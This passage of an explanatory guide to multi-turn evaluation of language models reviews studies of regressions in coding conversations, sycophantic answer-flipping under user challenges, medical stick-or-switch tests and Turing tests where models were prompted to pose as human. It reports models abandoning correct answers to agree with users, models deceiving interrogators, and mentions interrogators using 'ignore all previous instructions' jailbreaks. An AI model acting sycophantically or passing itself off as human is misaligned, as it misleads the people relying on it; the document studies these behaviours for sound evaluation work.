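In another experiment, the researchers gave a model the correct final list of requirements but left the old conversation in place. Its score rose from 0.367 to 0.549, still far below 0.778. As in the RECAP result, old messages seem to interfere even when the model has everything it needs, clearly stated.

### Programs that stop working

Programmers often ask a model to extend code it has already written, and each new feature can break an old one. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, tested this with 542 short Python tasks. After the model wrote a function, seven more messages asked it to check for invalid input, accept numbers written as text, store earlier results, add a feature, reorganise the code, keep usage statistics, and run faster. The researchers reran the original tests after every turn, changing only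 how the tests called the code after the model reorganised it.

On 40% to 73% of tasks, depending on the model, the final answer passed fewer of the original tests than the first answer. GPT-4o's average pass rate fell from 90.2% to 72.4%, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 76.1% to 31.6%. For five of the six models, the largest drop came at the second or third turn. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and each was run only once per task.

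Four of the researchers classified 384 failures by hand. They attributed 56% to conflicts between new code and earlier requirements, and 21% to the model forgetting a requirement. The most common single fault was a new input check that rejected valid input.

The requests may have caused some of the conflicts. Every task received the same seven, and some may not have suited the task. For example, accepting numbers written as text could be an awkward change for a function that is supposed to treat text differently from numbers. No version put all eight requests in one message, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from the conversation and how much from the difficulty of satisfying eight requirements at once.

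Ma and colleagues also tried two remedies with DeepSeek-V3. Repeating the earlier requirements in each message raised its final pass rate from 75.8% to 80.1%. But that run had started 3.6 points higher by chance, so the reminders may have helped very little. Rerunning the tests after each turn worked better. If the new code passed fewer tests than the previous version, the software returned the last working version to the model for one more try. With this check, the final pass rate was 87.9%, and the share of tasks that got worse fell from 43.2% to 12.5%. The retries relied on the same tests that determined the score, so the gain would probably be smaller on behaviour that no test covers.

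### Follow-up requests and near-perfect scores

A follow-up can also be a new request that depends on an earlier answer. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) gives a model online tools and starts with a vague request, such as when the big game is. The model has to find out which sport and team the user means, then handle two follow-up requests. Claude Opus 4.8 did best of nine models, completing 69.6% of individual requests but all three requests in only 39.8% of conversations.

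All nine models did worse on both follow-ups than on the first request. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 74.7% of first requests, 65.4% of second requests and 68.6% of third requests. Gholami and colleagues warn that these results do not isolate the effect of continuing a conversation. The model that judged the answers saw only the tool results from the current request, so a correct answer that reused an earlier result could look unsupported. The researchers have not measured how much this affected the scores. The tool results were also stored or simulated, and a simulated user wrote the follow-ups, which may have been harder than the opening requests.

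The conversations also show that good dialogue can be a misleading sign of competence. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest overall score for dialogue quality, which included consistency and efficiency, but ranked second from last for completing requests. It made the fewest tool calls, which raised its efficiency score whether or not the user got an answer.

Some tests with several turns produce much higher scores. In Bonás, Malaquias Junior and colleagues' *CAPITU* (2026), models write about Brazilian literature while following rules that a program can check, such as a word limit or a minimum number of words with a certain ending. Each of the three turns adds a rule. Gemini 3 Pro followed every rule throughout 95 of the 100 conversations and GPT-5-mini did so in 96, although the weakest models did so in only 60. But each message repeats all the earlier rules, as in SNOWBALL, and asks for a new piece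 of writing, so a model can score well without collecting facts scattered across messages or abandoning a wrong answer.

The best design for the lease test therefore depends on how the law firm's staff use the model. If they paste in the whole lease and ask a complete question, single-message tests are a reasonable guide. If they add facts as they go, the tester should shard some questions, hold back at least one fact that changes the answer, and run FULL and CONCAT on the same leases.

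## Challenging an answer over several turns

In a sharded task the user keeps supplying facts, so the model often has a good reason to change its answer. A user can also question an answer without adding any facts. Suppose the tenant in the lease memo must give six months' notice to leave on 31 March 2028, and the model correctly puts the deadline at 30 September 2027. A tester can express doubt ("Are you sure?"), suggest a wrong alternative ("I think it's 31 October"), or argue for it ("October to March is six months, so 31 October is early enough").

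The tester can offer a real correction only in a conversation where the model has made a mistake. If the model has answered 31 October, the date in the memo, the tester can point out that this leaves only five months. A competent lawyer would keep the right date under all three wrong challenges, but would abandon the wrong one after being corrected.

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. It probably comes partly from training on human ratings, because raters sometimes prefer an agreeable wrong answer to a correct one. Changing an answer is not always sycophantic, since the user may be right.

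### How often models give up a right answer

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the 2023 FlipFlop experiment, asking only "Are you sure?" changed an average of 46% of answers across ten models and seven tasks. Some newer models change their answers much less often, but the result can depend on how the challenge is worded. *Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) gave four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions, then followed each answer with "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!" in separate conversations.

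| Model | Right at first | Right after "Are you sure?" | Right after "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 77 |

Claude seemed steady and GPT-5.2 very unreliable when asked "Are you sure?", but their ranking reversed when they were told "You are wrong!", so a tester who used only one of these challenges would have been misled. The paper's overall score partly obscures such differences because it averages accuracy before and after the challenge. For "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 scores 50 out of 100 despite abandoning more than half of its right answers, while Llama scores 38 even though its accuracy improved.

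A challenge can be much more likely to sway a model if it names a wrong answer. Gupta and colleagues found this in examining SycEval, a benchmark that compares objections made before a model answers with objections made afterwards. SycEval reported more sycophancy when the objection came first. But at the two weakest of its four levels of pressure, only the early objection named an answer. Naming an answer in the later objection too raised the share of replies that matched the user's suggestion by 14 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model and task. When both objections named an answer, the early one had less effect in three of five comparisons, the opposite of SycEval's result.

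Moving the instruction about how to format the reply from the challenge to the original question raised one model's rate of giving way by 19 points and lowered another's by about 8, on the same 36 questions. All these models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the effects may differ in size for larger models.

*Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models abandon right answers when they read an opposing argument, without an insistent user. Models were told to argue for a wrong option in a multiple-choice question. In a new conversation, a model answered the question and, if it was right, read the argument and answered again. GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4% of its right answers. Across seven models, the rate ranged from 17.5% for Qwen3.5-35B to 97.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. On average, ten-sentence arguments were hardly more effective than single sentences. Telling a model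 that it had written the argument itself raised the rate by about 7 percentage points.

The researchers turned off the models' reasoning modes, though reasoning might have helped the models find the flaws. They also introduced each argument by telling the model that the argument supported another choice "as correct", which could itself suggest that the model's first answer was wrong.

### Why some challenges must be correct

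A program that never changed its answer would get a perfect score on that test, because the researchers challenged only right answers, arguing for wrong ones instead. A tester therefore has to challenge wrong answers too and report how often the model corrects them.

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, shows how the two rates combine. Suppose a model answers a share *a* of questions correctly. When challenged, it gives up a share *k* of its right answers and corrects a share *c* of its wrong ones. Its accuracy then changes by:

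(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

This is positive when *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). In one of Lee's experiments, the small model Qwen3-4B started at 66.0%, gave up 13.6% of its right answers and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones, so its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. A model with the same two rates that started at 80% would have lost about 2 points, because it had more right answers to lose.

The challenge in this experiment was "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", which contains no information about the answer. Random switching can't explain all the corrections. Each question had four options, so a model that replaced every wrong answer with another option at random would have corrected only a third of them.

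The model needed a long enough reply to work through the question again. When Lee limited its reply to 96 tokens instead of 1,024, the model corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers, and its accuracy fell slightly. A test that requires an immediate final answer can therefore miss most of a model's ability to correct itself.

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) found almost no such corrections on short factual questions. Qwen2.5-7B gave 81 wrong answers that it kept when the question was repeated once. Asking again over several more turns fixed two of them, and asking in a new conversation fixed none. Stating the correct answer fixed 75% to 95%, depending on the phrasing. The two results are compatible, since further reasoning can fix a bad deduction but can't supply a fact the model never learned. Tran's follow-ups also asked for brief answers.

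A model that accepts the correct answer may only have copied it. In Tran's experiments, models also adopted plausible wrong answers, and on two question sets, 70% to 91% of the repaired answers from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 8B repeated the user's words exactly. A better correction for the lease would mention the five-month gap but leave the model to work out the date. The tester should also make an incorrect challenge in the same form and compare how often the model accepts correct and incorrect challenges.

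Training against sycophancy can also cause the opposite problem. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship advice. Anthropic's later system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes markedly less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more replies that were too discouraging or dismissive. A*STAR's *AI's peer pressure problem in persuasion* (2026) describes how researchers in Singapore have tried to avoid such trade-offs by training on examples of both good and bad persuasion.

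### Stick or switch

Users often suggest one possibility after another instead of repeating an objection. A patient might ask whether a rash is eczema, then psoriasis, then ringworm. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) turns multiple-choice medical questions into conversations of this kind, a method called "stick-or-switch".

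The questions came from three sets. MedQA follows the style of the US medical licensing exam, MedMCQA comes from Indian medical entrance exams, and JAMA Clinical Challenges describes real cases from medical journals. Fifteen open models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, each answered 1,200 questions from each set. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 each answered 400 per set because they cost more to run.

A model first chooses between two options. If it chooses correctly, the next message offers another option from the original question and asks whether the model wants to stick to its answer or switch. This continues until the model switches wrongly or the options run out. The researchers measured three things:

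- *Positive conviction* is how often a model chooses the correct answer and keeps it through all the wrong suggestions.
- *Negative conviction* is how often it keeps an abstention. The researchers remove the correct answer, so the model should choose "none of the above" and stay with it.
- *Flexibility* is how well a model that has abstained recognises the correct answer when the user suggests it. For comparison, the researchers also measure how often it accepts another wrong answer at the same point.

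The formula for both kinds of conviction gives the share of questions on which the model still holds the target answer after *T* choices:

C_T = (1/*n*) Σᵢ Πₜ 1(the model's choice *t* on question *i* is the target)

Here *n* is the number of questions, and the last term is 1 if the model makes the right choice and 0 if it does not. Multiplying the terms for a question gives 1 only if every choice so far was right, so a single wrong switch makes the product 0 for that turn and all later ones.

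Under this rule, a model that starts with 90% of its answers right and has a 5% chance of abandoning a right answer after each of three wrong suggestions will end with 0.90 × 0.95³, or about 77%, of its answers still right.

The 17 models averaged 57.4% on MedQA, 52.5% on JAMA and 59.3% on MedMCQA when shown all the options at once. They did better when choosing between only two options, but by the end of the conversations they held the correct answer on 41.0%, 38.9% and 42.0% of questions.

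Splitting up the options would not lower the score of a model that ranked them consistently. If it ranked the correct answer first, it would choose that answer in every comparison, whether the alternatives were presented together or one at a time. The loss must therefore come from inconsistent choices. Guo and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings makes models favour whatever the user has just suggested. But ordinary variation between rollouts would also add up over several choices. A tester could check by presenting each pair of options in a new conversation and counting a question as correct only if the model gets every pair right. If the score was just as low, pressure from the user would not be needed to explain the loss.

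Three models may also inflate the average loss. The versions of Qwen 3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters all finished at about 6% on MedQA and 13% on JAMA and MedMCQA. Tossing a coin at each choice would give 12.5% after three choices and 6.25% after four. The similarity of the results across model sizes suggests a problem with the prompt or the answer format, though the paper treats them as genuine failures. Without these three models, the average loss falls from 16.4 to 7.6 points on MedQA, from 13.5 to 6.9 on JAMA, and from 17.3 to 9.8 on MedMCQA.

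### Holding an abstention

GPT-5.2 kept nearly all its correct answers, but far fewer abstentions:

| Question set | Accuracy with all options shown | Correct answer held to the end | Abstention held to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 90.5% | 89.8% | 69.5% |
| JAMA Clinical Challenges | 78.5% | 76.2% | 49.0% |
| MedMCQA | 84.0% | 81.5% | 48.8% |

On the JAMA questions, Guo and colleagues report a loss of 2.3 points for correct answers and 29.5 points for abstentions. They measure both losses from the model's accuracy when the correct answer is on the list, so the 29.5 points include any difficulty GPT-5.2 had, before the user suggested more options, in recognising that none of the listed ones was right.

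The flexibility results allow a rough estimate of that difficulty. After abstaining on a JAMA question, GPT-5.2 accepted a second wrong suggestion 20.1% of the time. If it was equally likely to accept a third, it must have abstained correctly at the first choice on about 77% of questions to finish with 49%. It would then have failed 23% of the questions at the first choice and another 28% at later suggestions.

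The final scores avoid the problem with the starting point, and they also suggest that abstentions are harder to hold than correct answers. Across all 17 models, an average of between 20% and 25% of abstentions lasted to the end, about half the share for correct answers. Exceptions included Llama 3.1 8B, which held more abstentions than correct answers on MedQA.

Guo and colleagues again suspect training that rewards agreement, but defending an abstention may also be harder than defending a diagnosis. A model with the correct diagnosis can compare it with each new suggestion, and the correct one should fit the case better, whereas a model that has abstained must judge whether each suggestion fits well enough on its own. Exam questions usually include a correct option, so accepting one is a reasonable guess. "None of the above" also refers only to the options already shown, so a new suggestion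 partly changes the question.

The flexibility test again shows why models should be tested with correct suggestions as well as wrong ones. After abstaining on JAMA questions, GPT-4o accepted the correct answer 94.4% of the time and GPT-5.2 accepted it 92.9% of the time. But GPT-4o also accepted 53.0% of wrong suggestions, compared with 20.1% for GPT-5.2. Guo and colleagues use the term *blind switching* for accepting right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate. The term fits the three Qwen models whose choices resembled coin tosses. Most other models accepted correct suggestions more often than wrong ones, and the average acceptance rates on MedQA were 66% and 36%, respectively.

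### Repeating the challenge

A user who gets a different answer may challenge that one too. He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, describe the result as a *Markov chain*, a process in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. Here the states are "right" and "wrong". With *k* and *c* defined as before, the accuracy after one more challenge is:

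*a*(1 − *k*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Suppose a model starts at 80% accuracy and, at every challenge, changes 10% of its right answers to wrong ones (*k*) and corrects 5% of its wrong ones (*c*). Its accuracy falls to 73%, then to 67%, and eventually settles near 33%, which is *c*/(*c* + *k*), the same as Lee's break-even point. Accuracy moves towards that figure whether it starts above or below it.

He and colleagues repeated one of three prompts, "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong", up to nine times. On mathematics questions, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 40.7% to a low of 30.1% with "Think again", and GPT-4.1-nano's fell from 31.5% to 19.1% with "You are wrong". On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of questions, GPT-4.1-nano started at about 10% and gained about 2 points. This gain need not reflect better thinking, because a model that starts below the score for guessing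 will drift up towards it if it switches between options at random.

To check whether the challenges caused the decline on the mathematics questions, the researchers gave Gemini 500 of those questions and repeated each one nine times without a challenge. This control kept the question and the number of turns the same, and accuracy moved by only 0.2 to 2.8 points.

The chain's prediction for "Think again" was within 0.4 points of GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy after ten turns and within 3.8 points of Gemini's. But the chain predicts averages and assumes the same switching rates for every question. A model may never change its answer to half the questions and keep changing its answer to the rest, so the long-run figure is little help in predicting how it will answer any particular question.

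*Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* (University of Arizona News, 2026) describes tests of seven models, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-R1, in long conversations. Some of the models alternately accepted and rejected the same false statement, a pattern the researchers call "reverberation". A tester who challenged such a model only once could find it either accepting or rejecting the statement.

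Among seven models that are now old, GPT-3.5 was the most likely to endorse false statements repeated in a conversation, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least likely. All seven were more easily misled on obscure topics, so a test that uses only well-known facts may make a model look steadier than it is. Under increasingly argumentative prompts, DeepSeek-R1 appeared the easiest to persuade, but mostly because it gave sarcastic answers that the researchers could not interpret reliably, so its ranking is doubtful. Four models corrected all their errors when given a second chance, but they would also need a second chance on their right answers to show that they could tell which answers needed correcting.

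### Pressure or a harder question?

Accuracy can also fall during a conversation because the later questions are harder. *THREADMED-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) tested five models on 238 real conversations, containing 948 questions, from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified medical professionals answer patients. GPT-4o compared each answer with the physician's and scored it 1, 0.5 or 0, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

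GPT-5 scored 75.2 on the patients' first questions, 64.3 on the second and 59.0 on the third. All five models' scores fell. Mistakes in the models' earlier answers may have lowered their later scores, so the researchers replaced those answers with the physicians' and asked the follow-up questions again.

| Model | First question | Third question, after the model's own answers | Third question, after the physician's answers |
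|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.2 | 59.0 | 50.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.3 | 47.3 | 50.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58.2 | 50.2 | 45.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3 | 42.6 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.1 | 40.1 | 35.7 |

Replacing the models' earlier answers with physicians' answers did not restore the scores, and for three models it lowered them further. Munnangi and Savage conclude that most of the decline comes from harder questions. This explanation is more convincing than the models' earlier mistakes, but the control doesn't measure difficulty directly. The physicians' answers averaged 62 words and GPT-5's averaged 386, so the replacement also removed a lot of text that might have helped. Follow-up answers may also be harder to match if a physician's short reply depends on personal judgement. Having a second physician answer the same questions would show how much of the decline also occurs in people.

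The control also casts doubt on the idea that one error causes the next. GPT-5 was wrong 38.6% of the time after a wrong answer and 6.3% after a fully correct one. But some medical cases are harder than others, and a model would tend to make several mistakes in those even if its answers didn't influence one another.

The patients in these conversations were seeking advice, and the test added no deliberate pressure, so GPT-5's 16-point decline does not measure sycophancy. The stick-or-switch test, by contrast, kept the case the same and changed only the suggestions.

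To separate the two effects in the lease test, a tester could ask each follow-up question once in a new conversation containing the lease and all the facts the user had given, once after an ordinary exchange about the lease, and once after the same exchange with a challenge to one of the model's answers. If the model did badly even in the new conversation, the question would be hard. A lower score after the ordinary exchange would suggest that the conversation itself had hurt the model's performance, and a further drop after the challenge would suggest that pressure had too.

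## Questioning a model live: the Turing test

Researchers who test models over several turns usually plan the follow-up questions in advance or have a program choose them. A person who questions a model live can choose each question after reading the last answer and keep pressing where an answer seems weak. In 1950, the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test based on this kind of live questioning.

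In Turing's "imitation game", an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden *witnesses*, a person and a machine. Each tries to convince the interrogator that it is the human. If interrogators can't reliably pick out the person, the machine passes.

Typing hides the witnesses' looks and voices but lets the interrogator ask about almost anything. Turing imagined requests for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. A program that relies on stock phrases can't prepare for such a wide range of questions, and even if one reply fits, a question about that reply would probably expose the program. The interrogator also makes up the questions during the test, so a developer can't train a model on them beforehand, as with a published benchmark.

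Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the witnesses correctly after five minutes of questioning. This was a forecast, though many people have since treated fooling 30% of interrogators as the pass mark. Each game has one person and one machine, so an interrogator who guesses at random will be wrong half the time, which makes a 50% error rate the natural standard.

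Some researchers use a simpler version in which the interrogator talks to one witness and decides whether it is human. An interrogator who judges every witness to be human would pass any program. In the three-party game, the human witness acts as a control, because the interrogator can judge the machine to be human only by judging the real person to be a machine.

### Jones and Bergen's experiment

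For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They released their first results in 2025, and the journal *PNAS* published the full paper in May 2026.

Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw both conversations on a split screen and had up to five minutes to question the witnesses before deciding which was human. The software delayed the machines' replies based on message length. Across 1,023 games, the typical conversation had only eight messages, about four from each side.

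Jones and Bergen tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B with two prompts. Both prompts instructed the model to convince the interrogator that it was human, and supplied background such as recent news. The *persona* prompt added an instruction to act as an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Jones and Bergen had chosen this persona after trying five prompts and seven models in an earlier experiment. GPT-4o, without the persona, and the 1960s program ELIZA served as baselines.

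| Machine witness | Students chose it as the human | Prolific participants chose it | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

ELIZA's score of 23% shows that the interrogators could detect at least some machines, since they would have chosen it as the human half the time if they had all been guessing. The rate is still high for such a simple program. Some interrogators said they chose ELIZA because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude or sarcastic.

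Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, see ELIZA's score as a sign of a poor set-up. They object that participants switched between roles, took no quiz on the instructions and earned no bonus for a correct choice. Carelessness may well have caused some errors, but random guessing pulls every score towards 50%, so it can't explain GPT-4.5's 73%.

LLaMa's result is less certain. Students chose it as the person in 49 of 108 games, which is not significantly below 50%. But the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 55%, so students may be able to identify the person almost two thirds of the time. Ruling that out would take many more games.

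Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human in 73% of these games. If its messages had been just like a person's, they would have chosen it about half the time, so they must have noticed some difference and mistaken it for a sign of being human. An interrogator who reversed every choice would have been right 73% of the time.

Jones and Bergen explain how a machine can beat people at a Turing test. Interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines write, and a model given a well-chosen persona may fit their idea of a person better than a real person who is being themselves. Giving the human witnesses the same persona instructions would test this, and Jones and Bergen acknowledge that people might then have matched the model. Their explanation is more convincing than that of Rahimov and colleagues, who, writing about an earlier two-party test, argue that a machine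 should never beat people and that such a result means the experiment went wrong.

### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Four messages give an interrogator little chance to follow up a suspicious answer, so Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games with 205 Prolific participants. Each game lasted 15 minutes, and nobody could end it early. The typical conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so GPT-5 replaced it, with the same persona. Interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%.

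Extending the games from five minutes to 15 was not enough to expose either language model, though it may have helped interrogators a little. Prolific participants chose LLaMa as the human 65% of the time and ELIZA 27% in the five-minute games, and both rates were around ten percentage points lower in the 15-minute games. Each drop is small enough to be due to chance, and the two experiments used different people. GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4.5 had, but the change of model could explain that as easily as the extra time. Within the 15-minute games, interrogators who exchanged more messages were no more accurate.

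### What interrogators asked

Extra time helps only an interrogator who asks revealing questions. In the five-minute games, 61% of interrogations included small talk, such as questions about the witness's job or day, and 50% included questions about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Interrogators asked directly whether the witness was human in 19% of games. Only 12% of games included the kind of questions Turing had imagined, which test knowledge or reasoning.

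The most accurate interrogators typed something strange, such as random letters or nonsense words, or tried to override the model's instructions with a *jailbreak*, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Questions about the weather or human experiences tended to work worst. Jones and Bergen suggest that models can easily imitate writing on these subjects because training text contains so much about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face.

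Few interrogators tried the strange messages, and those who did may have been better at the game anyway. A tester could check whether the messages themselves help by telling a random half of the interrogators to use them. The students did better than the Prolific participants with nearly every kind of question, perhaps because they could ask one another about campus life.

When interrogators explained their choices, 27% of the reasons concerned the witness's language, such as a typo, and 23% concerned the flow of the conversation. Some interrogators could only say that a witness felt right. Interrogators tended to choose more accurately when they cited how directly a witness handled questions, or the witness not knowing something an AI would know, so a model must sometimes hide what it knows to pass.

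Style also misled the crowd workers who rated models trained to imitate ChatGPT, but they were supposed to judge the quality of answers. In a Turing test, style is a reasonable clue to whether a witness is human. Relying on it becomes a problem when someone treats the verdict as a measure of the model's ability.

### Judging answers without asking questions

Much of what people read online comes from strangers they never question. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026) mostly tested this situation. Judges saw a single answer or a finished conversation and decided whether it came from a person or an AI.

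The researchers collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks:

- writing a caption for a picture
- giving the first word that another word brings to mind
- holding a conversation
- naming the main colour in a picture
- naming three things in a picture
- looking around a picture, with the AI systems predicting where a person's eyes would go

In all, 1,916 human judges and ten AI judges took part in 72,191 tests. The preprint, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2025), contains these rates of correct judgements:

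| Task | People judging human answers | People judging AI answers | AI judges, human answers | AI judges, AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 67% | 46% | 72% | 83% |
| Word associations | 58% | 47% | Better than people overall | Better than people overall |
| Conversation | 66% | 47% | 65% | 67% |
| Colours | 55% | 61% | Worse than people overall | Worse than people overall |
| Objects | 53% | 63% | 90% | 72% |
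| Eye movements | 63% | 50% | 79% | 80% |

People were right 53% to 58% of the time on each task, averaged across the two kinds of answer, which is only slightly better than guessing. The AI judges in the table did much better on most tasks, even though they saw only single sentences from the conversations.

These judges were simple classifiers trained on labelled examples, while the people had no practice. Zhang and colleagues also trained classifiers on only as many examples as people saw in a separate feedback experiment. People did better than these classifiers on captions and colours, and about as well on conversation. Practice therefore accounts for part of the classifiers' advantage, though people's own gains from feedback were small and not statistically significant.

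A score near 50% can also mean that judges don't know what to look for. When the researchers placed the same eye movements over different pictures, people did no better than chance at judging whether the movements were human. They noticed extreme cases, such as a gaze that stayed on one random spot, 82% of the time. So their poor results on eye movements are weak evidence that the AI systems imitated people well.

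A captioning model's accuracy did not determine how human it seemed. GIT scored higher than BLIP on the usual measures of caption quality, but BLIP was better at passing as a person.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a live test in which a judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo together. Judges identified the model every time, even when the human witnesses tried to sound like machines. This seems to support Turing's faith in free questioning, but the judges also had other clues. Some of the model's refusals identified it as an AI, and its replies differed from people's in length and timing.

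In a second live test, the researchers used Llama-3-70B with its safeguards disabled. In 188 trials, with up to eight exchanges per conversation, the 28 judges no longer caught the model every time, but they became more accurate as the number of exchanges increased. Conversation length made little difference for judges who only read finished conversations, even when the researchers doubled it from 24 messages to 48.

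Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025), in *The Collective Turing Test*, also examined length, using group discussions. They showed 203 participants pairs of Reddit threads under the same post. One thread was real, and either Llama 3 70B or GPT-4o had written the other, with the same number of comments and the same structure. Participants picked the real thread 61% of the time overall, 56% when the other was Llama's and 66% when it was GPT-4o's.

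Participants chose between two threads and were right in 61% of 1,205 judgements. Bouleimen and colleagues note that the 39% error rate exceeds the traditional 30% threshold. But guessing would have produced a 50% error rate. Over this many judgements, 61% is clearly better than guessing, so participants could tell the threads apart to some extent.

Participants did significantly better with eight comments than with one, but with 16 they were close to guessing again, so longer threads did not make the choice easier overall. They may have lost concentration, or the longer threads may have contained more natural-looking variety. Most participants who were right at least 80% of the time mentioned style, especially the lack of sarcasm or humour in the generated threads. About half mentioned content, such as comments that agreed too readily or explained too much.

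### Does passing show intelligence?

Turing argued that if we can't tell a machine's conversation from a person's, we have no grounds for calling only the person intelligent. The test's advantage over most benchmarks is that an interrogator can move from jokes to arithmetic to the witness's childhood and look for contradictions. Jones and Bergen add that a machine can't pass the three-party version with simple tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than about half of the people it competes with. A 2026 review, *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, treats the original test as arguably passed, but as only one piece of evidence about a chatbot's intelligence.

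Critics reply that the result depends too much on the interrogator. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* calls the game a test of the observer's gullibility. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* describes an older objection from the philosopher Ned Block, that a system could give humanlike replies without any real thinking, for example by looking each one up in an enormous table. Nobody could build that table, but the example shows that a witness's replies don't establish how it produced them.

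Failing the test is weak evidence too, because an intelligent machine might fail by honestly saying it is a machine or by knowing too much. Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford objected in 1995 that the test rewards programs for lying, and thought computing should aim to extend human abilities rather than mimic them. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, a Cambridge University centre for AI research, describes an August article in *Science* that also calls for an end to judging AI by how well it imitates or matches people.

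Jones and Bergen's own figures support the critics' doubts about the test as a measure of intelligence. GPT-4o can write programs and solve mathematics problems that ELIZA can't, yet interrogators judged the two to be human about equally often. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score without changing the underlying model. A measure of intelligence should separate GPT-4o from ELIZA, and it probably shouldn't depend so much on whether the model uses slang. Benjamin Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

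Keeping up an open conversation in character takes some intelligence, and ELIZA shows how far a program gets without it. But interrogators rarely asked for difficult reasoning, so a pass doesn't show how well the model would have handled it. The results firmly support only the narrower conclusion that people could easily take the model for a person under these conditions, which still matters for fraud and online manipulation.

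### Longer tests and better judges

Jones and Bergen suggest tests lasting an hour or more, with experts in AI or psychology as interrogators, rewards for correct choices, and practice with feedback. Rahimov and colleagues would also like witnesses to do real work, such as building a website, and would let both the human and the machine use the internet and other AI systems.

The evidence for these changes is mixed. Rahimov and colleagues describe an earlier three-party test with no time limit in which interrogators identified GPT-4 Turbo 97% of the time. They attribute this to the longer conversations, but the model was older, and a different prompt could have made a large difference. Zhang and colleagues found that 33 AI experts were better than other people at recognising AI answers, though no better at recognising human ones. But in Jones and Bergen's games, interrogators who said they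 knew more about language models were not consistently more accurate.

Rahimov and colleagues compared an easy test with a tougher one. In the easy test, people talked to a single AI for two minutes. In the tougher one, they talked to an AI and a person for five minutes, after a quiz on the instructions. The interrogator and the human witness worked together, and each could double their 50-cent payment if the interrogator chose correctly. An off-the-shelf language model could pass the easy test but failed the tougher one. Because the researchers changed several things at once, it isn't clear which change made the model fail. The extra time alone seems an unlikely explanation, because models had passed Jones and Bergen's five-minute test.

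Someone designing a longer test should therefore change one condition at a time. The same interrogators could play five-minute and one-hour games against the same model in random order, with only some interrogators receiving a bonus. The tester should also record the interrogators' questions, because an hour of small talk may reveal no more than five minutes of it.

For the lease test, a property lawyer could act as interrogator, questioning the model and a junior colleague about the same lease. The lawyer would choose the questions freely and mark each answer right or wrong before guessing which witness was the machine. Scoring the answers separately from the guess would count a wrong notice date against the model even if it convincingly imitated a junior lawyer.

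## Telling a model's failure from a fault in the test

If the lawyer marks a model's notice date wrong, the mistake may be the lawyer's. Researchers often ask whether a language model's success reflects real ability, but Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, point out that they seldom ask the same about its failures. A capable model can look incapable for at least seven reasons:

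| Possible fault | Example from the lease test | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer key | The lawyer overlooked an amendment | A second lawyer answers without seeing the key |
| Bad grader | Software rejects "30 Sept 2027" because the key has "30 September 2027" | Read a sample of the rejected answers |
| Output limit | The reply stops before it reaches the date | Look for unfinished replies and request a shorter format |
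| Ambiguous wording | "When can the tenant give notice?" could mean the first or the last possible day | Ask several people what the question means |
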